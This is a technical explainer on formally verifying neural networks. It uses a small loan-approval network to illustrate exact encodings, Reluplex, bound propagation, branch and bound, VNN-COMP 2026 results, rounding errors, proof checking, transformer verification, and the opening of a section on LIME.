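Any solution is an applicant whom the network would refuse. If no solution exists, the network approves everyone in the set, and the property is proved. Specification files in the standard format for such questions state the property in negated form, describing what a counterexample would look like, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

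Almost everything in the list is linear, meaning that variables are multiplied by fixed numbers, added up and compared with another fixed number. Computers can quickly solve large systems of linear constraints, a task known as linear programming. The two ReLUs are the only obstacle to using it here, because each has a bend at zero.

### Encoding a ReLU

The verifier first checks whether a neuron's input can cross zero. In this set of applicants, the gap between income and debt, x1 - x2, lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The input to h1 is therefore always positive, and the verifier can replace h1 with the gap. Researchers call such a neuron stable. The input to h2, z = x1 - x2 - 0.5, lies between -0.1 and 0.3, so h2 is unstable, meaning that it is zero for some applicants and positive for others.

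Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode an unstable neuron with an extra variable a that can only be 0 or 1. For h2, the constraints are:

- h2 ≥ 0
- h2 ≥ z
- h2 ≤ 0.3a
- h2 ≤ z + 0.1(1 - a)

When a = 1, the last constraint becomes h2 ≤ z. Together with h2 ≥ z, it forces h2 to equal its input z, as in an active ReLU. When a = 0, the third constraint becomes h2 ≤ 0, so h2 must be zero. The numbers 0.3 and 0.1 come from the limits on z and are just large enough that the constraint not needed in each case has no effect.

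The search now has two cases, and both are linear. If a = 1, the score is (x1 - x2) - (x1 - x2 - 0.5) = 0.5. If a = 0, the score equals the gap, which is at least 0.4. Neither case allows a score of 0.2 or less, so no counterexample exists, which proves the property. If the bank had asked about incomes of 0.4 or more, the solver could have returned a counterexample, such as an applicant with income 0.4 and debt 0.3, who scores 0.1.

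A classifier with several outputs needs a slightly longer specification. To prove that a network still classifies a digit as an 8 when the image is blurred, the verifier searches for a blurred version in which any of the other nine digits scores higher.

### Reluplex

A solver that tries both states of each of n unstable neurons may have to check 2^n cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that puts off splitting into cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts from values that satisfy the equations but may break some of the variables' limits. It then repeatedly moves a variable back within its limits, adjusting others to keep the equations true. It stops when every variable is within its limits, or when no adjustment can bring one back within them.

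Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU. In the loan example, it could start with a gap of 0.4 and an output of 0.2 from h2. These values give a score of 0.2 and satisfy every linear constraint, but the input to h2 is -0.1, so its output should be zero. Setting the output to zero raises the score to 0.4, which is over the limit. Raising the output again to lower the score violates the ReLU again.

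If the repairs to a neuron keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five repairs, which worked well in their experiments. For the loan network, both cases lead to a contradiction, so Reluplex returns "unsatisfiable".

Each split also tightens the limits on other variables, which can determine whether other neurons are active or inactive without splitting them. In networks with 300 ReLUs for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the rest. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it identifies which split caused it, so it can undo several splits at once instead of only the latest.

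Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about these networks, with a time limit of four hours. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Two of the four SMT solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems, answered three within a second each, but timed out whenever it had to split cases.

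### Why the worst case is hard

Postponing the splits helps in practice, but probably no algorithm can avoid exponential time on every network. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the problem's size. It is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give fast algorithms for all of them.

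The proof starts from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem about formulas such as this one:

(P ∨ Q ∨ R) ∧ (¬P ∨ Q ∨ ¬R) ∧ (¬Q ∨ R ∨ T)

The formula is satisfiable if all the bracketed clauses can be true at once. A small network can represent the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not P" as 1 - P, and each clause as 1 - ReLU(1 - the sum of its three terms), which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if none is. The output is the sum of the clause values. With Q and R true and the others false, every clause gives 1 and the output is 3. With only Q true, the last clause gives 0 and the output is 2. A verifier that determines whether the output can reach 3 therefore also determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

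But the network's inputs can also be fractions. If P is 0.5, then "not P" is also 0.5, and the two could jointly satisfy a clause that neither should satisfy alone. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that these neurons allow every value between 0 and 1. They repaired the proof with the expression ReLU(0.5 - x) + ReLU(x - 0.5), which equals 0.5 at x = 0 and x = 1 and is smaller everywhere in between.

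The argument that the problem belongs to NP had a gap too. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but did not show that whenever counterexamples exist, at least one has few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive. The remaining constraints are then linear, and linear programming can solve them quickly.

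Their version also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number is bounded, the problem takes only polynomial time, however many inputs and weighted sums there are. If the number is unbounded, the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. The two neurons of the loan network have four combinations of states, whereas 300 neurons have more than 10^90. The result is about the worst case, and many of those combinations are impossible for a given set of inputs or easy to rule out together.

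### Computing guaranteed limits

Most leading verifiers try to avoid the search by first calculating how low or high the output could go. This is a form of abstract interpretation, which replaces a set that is hard to compute exactly with a simpler shape that contains it. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes how each operation in the network gets a counterpart that acts on whole shapes and never leaves out a true output. The method is therefore sound, because if every point in the final shape meets the requirement, the network must meet it too. It is also incomplete, because any points that fail may be artefacts of the simplification, so the verifier can only answer "unknown".

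The simplest shape is an interval. Bound propagation with intervals takes the upper and lower limits on the inputs and computes limits for each layer in turn. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. In the loan network, h1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and h2 lies between 0 and 0.3. The lower limit on the score is therefore 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1. This is below 0.2, so the calculation does not prove the property.

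The figure of 0.1 is too pessimistic because it combines values from two different applicants. An h1 of 0.4 requires a gap of 0.4, while an h2 of 0.3 requires a gap of 0.8. Intervals show the limits of each neuron but not that both neurons depend on the same gap.

These errors compound from layer to layer. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced tighter limits with intervals at some points inside networks that classify handwritten digits. The limits on the output moved by up to 6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by almost 800 in one with six layers.

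#### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps each neuron as a formula in the inputs. On a graph of h2 against its input z, the ReLU runs flat from z = -0.1 to zero and then rises to 0.3 at z = 0.3. A straight line between the two end points lies on or above the whole graph. For a neuron whose input runs from l to u, with l negative and u positive, that line gives

h ≤ u/(u - l) × (z - l)

For h2, this gives h2 ≤ 0.3/0.4 × (z + 0.1), or h2 ≤ 0.75(x1 - x2 - 0.4). Together with h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ z, this bound encloses a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) used this triangle to give a solver a linear approximation of the whole network. Tjeng and colleagues point out that their encoding reduces to the same triangle if a can take any value between 0 and 1.

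The score is the gap minus h2, so it is lowest when h2 is as high as the line allows:

s ≥ (x1 - x2) - 0.75(x1 - x2 - 0.4) = 0.25(x1 - x2) + 0.3

The gap is at least 0.4, so the score is at least 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.4. This is above 0.2, which proves that the bank approves every applicant in the set. Combining the two occurrences of the gap before putting in any numbers gives a tighter bound than intervals do.

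A method called CROWN can find a lower limit on a deep network's score. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beta-CROWN*, it works back from the output to the inputs, replacing each unstable neuron with a line. It uses the upper line for neurons that reduce the score and a lower line for those that increase it. The resulting limit is looser than that from linear programming with the full triangle, because CROWN uses only one lower line at a time. But CROWN consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) perform very quickly.

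The lower line can be h ≥ αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. Every slope in this range gives a valid limit, but some can give a much more precise one. Suppose the bank wants an upper limit on the score. With this line, the score is at most (x1 - x2) - α(x1 - x2 - 0.5). This expression is largest when the gap is 0.8, where it equals 0.8 - 0.3α. A slope of 0 gives a limit of 0.8, and a slope of 1 gives 0.5, the true maximum. *Fast and Complete* (2020) tunes such slopes by gradient steps, much as training tunes weights, in a method known as α-CROWN.

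ReLU is convenient to bound with lines because it consists of two straight pieces. Smooth activation functions need different bounding lines, which are harder to place well. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) approximates the activation function with several straight pieces, extends these into upper and lower envelopes, and builds the bounding lines from the envelopes.

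#### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another shape that preserves dependencies between neurons. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, describe it as a centre plus movements in several fixed directions, each controlled by a variable between -1 and 1. For the loan applicants, income is 0.8 + 0.1e1 and debt is 0.2 + 0.1e2, so the gap is 0.6 + 0.1e1 - 0.1e2. Weighted sums keep this form exactly. Each unstable ReLU adds a new variable to cover the error of approximating it:

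- h1 = 0.6 + 0.1e1 - 0.1e2
- h2 = 0.1125 + 0.075e1 - 0.075e2 + 0.0375e3
- s = 0.4875 + 0.025e1 - 0.025e2 - 0.0375e3

Much of e1 and e2 cancels in the subtraction. The score lies within 0.025 + 0.025 + 0.0375 = 0.0875 of the centre, which gives a range from 0.4 to 0.575. This proves approval, but the upper limit exceeds the true maximum of 0.5. A zonotope must be symmetric about its centre, so it encloses the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram instead of a triangle. The excess can be larger. In a similar two-neuron example by Athavale and colleagues, the zonotope allows outputs up to 3, although the true maximum is 2. Debbas and colleagues tighten the shape by adding the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, but the verifier then has to solve linear programs again.

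| Method | Guaranteed range of the score | Proves a score above 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.1 to 0.8 | no |
| Zonotope | 0.4 to 0.575 | yes |
| Linear bounds with α = 0 | 0.4 to 0.8 | yes |
| Linear bounds with α = 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | yes |
| Exact calculation | 0.4 to 0.5 | yes |

### Branch and bound

If the limits are too loose to settle a question, a verifier can divide the problem into smaller parts and calculate new limits for each. This method, called branch and bound, discards every part in which the limits prove the property and divides the others again.

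One option is to divide the set of inputs, which lets even the interval method prove the property for the loan network. Halving the range of incomes at 0.8 raises the lowest guaranteed score from 0.1 to 0.2, which is still not enough because approval requires more than 0.2. Halving the range of debts as well makes four boxes, each with a guaranteed score of at least 0.3, which completes the proof. But an image may have hundreds of pixels, and halving the range of each one would produce far too many boxes to check. Dividing the inputs therefore works best for networks with few inputs, such as controllers for aircraft or robots.

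The alternative is to split on the state of an unstable neuron. In the loan network, the obvious split is on the sign of x1 - x2 - 0.5. If this value is zero or positive, the score is exactly 0.5. If it is negative, h2 is zero and the score equals the gap, which is at least 0.4. The split confirms that the true minimum is 0.4, which occurs for an applicant with income 0.7 and debt 0.3. Once a verifier has split every unstable neuron, the limits are exact. Branch and bound is therefore complete, although the number of cases can double with every split.

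The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition. It adds a way to make use of the splits themselves. In the case where the gap is below 0.5, the score must be below 0.5 too. But CROWN would still calculate its limits over the original range of incomes and debts, in which the gap reaches 0.8, and would report an upper limit of 0.8. Wang and colleagues add the missing condition to the formula, multiplied by a number β that cannot be negative:

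s ≤ (x1 - x2) + β(0.5 - (x1 - x2))

The added term is never negative in this case, so the limit is valid for any such β. The limit is still 0.8 with β = 0 but falls to 0.5 with β = 1. The verifier tunes all the α and β values together by gradient steps, instead of solving a linear program for every case as earlier verifiers did. Wang and colleagues report that this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster.

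The order of the splits also matters, so α,β-CROWN can estimate how much splitting each candidate neuron would improve the limits and start with the most promising one. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a GPU can process tens of thousands of parts at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses the encoding with 0-or-1 variables, with limits from α-CROWN as the constants.

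### Tightness and cost

Tight limits reduce the number of splits needed later, but they take longer to calculate. Tjeng and colleagues found that a verifier can get much of the benefit in less time by calculating tight limits only where they could make a difference. Their program first computes interval limits for each neuron, and solves linear programs to get tighter limits only if the interval limits don't show that the neuron is stable. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, this took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 seconds when the program used linear programming from the start.

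Restricting the calculation to the inputs in question made a bigger difference. When the program computed its limits for all possible images instead of for small changes to a given one, the average time rose to 58 seconds, plus an hour of preparation. Far more neurons can change state across all images than across small changes to one, so the solver had to search hundreds of cases instead of about two.

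Small choices in the encoding have similar effects. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares the constraints above with an older version that uses the larger of the two constants in both places. For h2, this puts 0.3 instead of 0.1 in the last constraint. Both versions are exact when a is 0 or 1. But if a can be a fraction, as in the first stage of most solvers, the older version guarantees a score of only 0.3 instead of 0.4.

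Treating each of a neuron's inputs separately, instead of only their sum, can give a tighter description of a single neuron than the triangle does. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the tightest linear description, but the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In practice, one adds only the constraints that the current solution violates. On small digit classifiers, this was seven times faster than using Gurobi's own methods.

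A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. CROWN usually stores the network's weights and large matrices of coefficients on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two GPUs, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the limits. During branch and bound, however, the slopes α took up more memory than the weights.

### Training for easier proofs

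Changing the network can also reduce the computation a proof needs. Tjeng and colleagues describe two kinds of training that aim to make networks robust. Adversarial training searches for small changes to each example that cause large errors, then trains the network on the changed examples. This can make the network more robust, but it gives no guarantee because the search may miss the worst change. Certified training calculates a guaranteed limit on the worst error and adjusts the weights to reduce that limit.

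In the loan network, certified training could adjust the 0.5 inside h2. If t replaces 0.5, the interval method gives a lowest score of 0.4 - (0.8 - t), or t - 0.4, so raising t raises this guaranteed minimum. At t = 0.61 the minimum is 0.21, and intervals alone are enough to prove approval. At t = 0.8, h2 is zero for every applicant in the set, and the interval limits are exact.

The true minimum score stays at 0.4 throughout, so training did not lower these applicants' risk of refusal. It only reduced the computation needed for the proof. Training also changed the maximum score in group 0 from 0.5 to t, which is harmless here because any score above 0.2 leads to approval. In general, though, a network has to fit its data as well as pass verification, and weights that are good for one purpose may be worse for the other.

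### What the proof says about the model

The bank can now guarantee that anyone in group 0 with an income between 0.7 and 0.9 and a debt between 0.1 and 0.3 will get a loan. The narrowest margin is 0.2 points, for the applicant with the lowest income and the highest debt in those ranges. This result covers infinitely many applicants, unlike MYCIN's trace, which covered a single consultation.

The result does not explain why the network approves them. A network that ignored income and debt and approved everyone in group 0 would pass the same check. So would one that used a proxy for race, provided it approved everyone in the set. The proof also covers only applicants in the set, which excludes anyone with an income of 0.69. To learn which details the decision depends on, the bank would have to ask a different question, such as which of an applicant's details guarantee approval whatever the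 others are.

A counterexample is similarly limited. It gives developers an exact input on which the network fails, which they can use for retraining, but it does not give a general reason for the failure.

The steps of the proof rarely help a reader. The proof for the loan network has two cases, which at least show the cap on the score. When Katz and colleagues checked one property of the collision-avoidance system, Reluplex needed more than 1.5 million splits to prove it for 41 networks. Each split records whether a neuron was active or inactive, and none of those neurons has a meaning that a pilot could question.

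## How large a network can be verified today, and how far can the verifier be trusted?

Three current verifiers can answer every standard question about the aircraft networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. The networks belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft when and how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. The 186 standard questions cover four properties of all 45 networks and six more properties of one network each. In the original tests, a question took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The limit is now 116 seconds per question, and the best tools need about two seconds for many questions.

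These results come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. It is the broadest public comparison of what the tools can prove, and it also records how often they are wrong.

### The 2026 competition

Each question in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers group related questions into benchmarks and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions in 2026, so the maximum score was 2,400.

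Thirteen tools competed. Ladner and colleagues counted eleven teams, probably because Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University each entered two tools. A year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked only seven.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
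| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
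| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner settled 94% of the questions. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, looks for a counterexample by gradient steps, then tries linear bounds, and stops without an answer if they are too loose. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the advantage of the more elaborate tools is mostly in finding proofs.

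The 94% applies to a selected set of problems. Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which ones belong in the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24. But the team made several of them harder for all the tools, including its own, by removing questions that the basic CROWN method could easily answer.

Vibecheck came second with code written largely by an AI model. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling a model what you want. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, the encoding that uses 0-or-1 variables, and a branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". Their laboratory's older tool, nnenum, finished eleventh. Bak has published on verification for years and co-wrote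 the competition's report, so the result doesn't show that a newcomer could have done the same.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, yet one with only 275 was beyond most of the tools.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter controller | 275 | 6 | two tools settled all 80 questions; no other tool proved any |
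| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | three tools settled all 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | no proofs; counterexamples for 36 of 45 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | five tools settled all 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | α,β-CROWN proved all 18 |

Some questions about VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, allow only one pixel of a photograph to change, although others allow all 150,528 input values to vary slightly. Changing one pixel leaves most neurons in the same state, so the verifier can treat those neurons as linear, however many there are. For the quadcopter controller, the verifier must check whether the aircraft stays stable throughout regions of positions and speeds, where even a small network can behave in many different ways.

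The loan network shows the same effect. For incomes from 0.7 to 0.9 and debts from 0.1 to 0.3, only h2 can change state, which leaves two cases. If the bank asks about every possible income and debt in group 0, both neurons can change state and there are three cases. The Relusplitter benchmark instead keeps the question and the function fixed and rewrites the network so that more of its neurons are unstable. The two leading tools still settled all 120 of its questions, while PyRAT settled 78%.

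The type of network matters too. The two vision transformers, which classify images with the architecture used in language models, have nearly 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16. They have only two and three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Their designers also replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties within the 100-second limit for each. The comparison with VGG-16 is not quite fair, because the transformer benchmark leaves out easy properties.

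### Certified accuracy

Passing a few hundred selected questions is weak evidence of how well a classifier performs on ordinary images. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has also proved that no change to the image up to a stated size would alter the network's answer.

Ladner and colleagues give both figures for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University produced with certified training. Four sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories, and two sort photographs from TinyImageNet into 200. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a permitted change of 2/255 lets each value in the image move by up to two steps. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

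| Dataset and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | regular | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | regular | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | regular | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

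Networks with guarantees against larger changes are much less accurate. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 networks misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images, and robustness has been proved for only about a third of all images.

The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. In the first two rows, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images. If every timeout had instead ended in a favourable answer, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the regular one 72.6%. The wide network's lower certified accuracy may therefore reflect the verifier's limits more than any weakness in the network. Across all six networks, the 2,994 timeouts took up almost 35 days of computing.

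### Wrong answers

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake, which the competition counts together. It can report an invalid counterexample, which does little harm because anyone can check it by running the network on it. Many of Agate's 955 errors are of this kind, because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. A verifier can also report "proved" when the property is false, which is more dangerous because the user has no comparable way to notice the mistake.

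The organisers don't know the right answer to most questions. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample, and if it does, the other tool loses 150 points. If no tool finds the counterexample, a false "proved" earns the same 10 points as a correct one.

On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the overall winner, and received the full 100 points. A program that printed "proved" every time would have scored just as well, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for such networks, but it made ten errors on other benchmarks.

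SobolBox is unsound by design. It runs the network on many sample inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports "proved" if none of them violates the property. Its author calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of image generators, it made two errors but got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

The penalty deters errors less than it seems to, because a negative total on a benchmark counts as zero. NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong or invalid answers on one benchmark of text classifiers, but it lost at most 100 of a possible 2,400 points for them and still finished fourth.

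Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 random logical formulas into networks, much like the 3-SAT construction in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the designer knows which. CORA made its only error here, and SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that the usual gradient search is unlikely to find. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it, and it exposed α,β-CROWN's only error in the main track, along with eight by NeuralSAT. The organisers plan to look into scoring such benchmarks against the known answers instead of relying on disagreements between tools.

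### Rounding

Some errors come from arithmetic instead of faulty code. An applicant to the bank in group 0 with income 0.8 and debt 0.6 has a score of exactly 0.2, which is just too low for a loan. But computers store numbers with a limited number of binary digits, which can't represent 0.8 or 0.6 exactly. In the common 64-bit format, the score is 0.20000000000000007, and the program approves the loan. In the 32-bit format, which neural networks often use, the score is about 0.19999999, and the program refuses it. A proof that the network refuses this applicant would hold for the formula but not for the 64-bit program.

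Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. PyRAT's developers say that it allows for rounding errors when it runs on a CPU, but they don't claim this for GPUs, which it uses for large networks. They ran their competition entry on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026.

The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of such problems. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the specification, as long as the gap was within a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, an applicant who scores 0.20005 would count as a refusal even though the network approves the loan. One tool could correctly prove that the network approves everyone in a set, while another received points for a "counterexample" from the same set.

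The input must now meet the specification exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with one fixed program. If the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but nobody can use the result to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this is a compromise, because that program also rounds its results.

### Proofs that another program can check

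A verifier can write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) presents a method of doing this, which researchers have built into a verifier called Marabou. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) considers the alternative, verifying the verifier itself, impractical for such complex, heavily optimised software.

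The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's splits. At the end of each branch, it lists a multiplier for each linear constraint, chosen so that the multiplied constraints add up to a contradiction. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution. The loan network needs two branches. In the branch where h2 is zero, the score s equals x1 - x2, so the constraints x1 ≥ 0.7, x2 ≤ 0.3 and s ≤ 0.2, each with a multiplier of 1, give 0.4 ≤ 0.2. In the branch where h2 is active, the score is 0.5, so s ≤ 0.2 becomes 0.5 ≤ 0.2.

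The checker goes through the tree and does the arithmetic, which is more stable because it involves no division. If rounding has led the verifier to wrongly report "proved", the check fails at the end of some branch and the user gets a warning.

This shifts the need for trust to the checker. Marabou's original checker was an ordinary C++ program, which could also have rounding errors and bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. The checker's developers used the prover to verify both the program and the mathematics it relies on, such as Farkas's lemma. The added reliability makes checking slower. For this reason, an earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users choose faster data structures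 that had not been proved correct, or accept parts of a proof without checking them.

Proof size is the main obstacle to wider use. A proof records many intermediate results, which fill the verifier's memory and slow the checker. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made proofs 37–82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30–88%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that verifiers also have to switch off any optimisation the proof format can't express. That work in progress proposes shorter proofs about a simplified network, which researchers would then have to link to the original network.

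No method is likely to keep every proof short, and doing so may be impossible. A format that did would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in the theory of computation. VNN-COMP doesn't require proofs for "proved" answers, although its organisers name requiring them as a longer-term goal.

### Transformers and language models

One way to apply these tools to language is to verify a small network attached to a language model. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns sentences into embeddings, which are lists of 30 numbers. A network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies them, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each test sentence, the designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contained all their embeddings. The verifier tries to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same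 label. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. The proofs don't cover the language model itself, so they guarantee nothing about a rewording whose embedding falls outside the box.

Verifying the transformer itself is harder because of attention, the step in which it compares the words of a text with one another. Attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, so the result is not linear. If q and k each lie between 0 and 1, their product is no larger than either, so a verifier can use q or k as a linear upper bound. When q is 0.9 and k is 0.1, the product is 0.09, so k is a good bound and q is a poor one. When the values are swapped, q is the better bound.

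Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The smaller of q and k equals q - ReLU(q - k), and verifiers already know how to bound a ReLU from below by a line with slope α. The result is the upper bound

qk ≤ (1 - α)q + αk

which is valid for every α from 0 to 1. The leading earlier method always used the equivalent of α = 0. Liu and colleagues adjust α for each product by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ordinary neurons.

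They tested ten models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Eight had between one and six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each of 1,400 tasks, the program looked for the largest change to one word's embedding that it could prove harmless. With one layer the new method did little better than the old one, but with six layers it could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large. The guarantee covers a synonym swap only if the synonym's embedding lies within the certified distance. It applies to a change to one word, in a model that outputs a label rather than text.

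A proof about a text generator would have to cover far more inputs. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so checking them one by one is infeasible. They propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a numerical weight on each move between them. Algorithms for analysing such machines have long existed.

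Agarwal and colleagues' method is so far a theoretical proposal for a transformer with one layer. It first rewrites attention as a network that reads one word at a time, although the published construction uses information about the last word from the first step. It then builds a table of the network's outputs for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a length of three, the table would have more than 10^14 rows. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required kept them from trying the method on real transformers. The developers of NeuralSAT have begun work on larger models with *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), presented in its subtitle as a step "towards" enclosing the outputs of large GPT models.

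Agarwal and colleagues also offer a test that needs only samples of a model's output. It checks, with a chosen level of confidence, whether the model's probabilities are close to those of a known automaton. Even when the test correctly finds that they are close, the model could still produce forbidden texts that the automaton never produces. If the permitted distance is 0.01, this could happen once in every 200 outputs.

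## Can logic explain a single decision?

A person who applies for a loan usually wants to know why the bank made its decision in her case. The proofs described so far cover whole sets of applicants, but they don't show which details of one application settled the outcome. Most tools for finding those details estimate them by running the model on many altered inputs. Some researchers instead use a solver to prove which details were enough for the decision.

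Two invented applicants to the loan network, Ana and Ben, make these methods easier to compare. Both belong to group 0 and have an income of 0.8. Ana's debt is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.5. Ana scores 0.5 and Ben scores 0.3, so both get a loan.

### LIME, Anchors and SHAP

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. For applicants whose income and debt are each within 0.05 of Ben's, the loan network's score is exactly income minus debt, minus another 0.2 for those in group 1. LIME could therefore report weights of 1 for income, -1 for debt and -0.2 for being in group 1, which describe the network well near Ben. The formula fails further away. For someone in group 0 with income 1 and debt 0.1, it predicts a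 score of 0.9, but the network gives 0.5.

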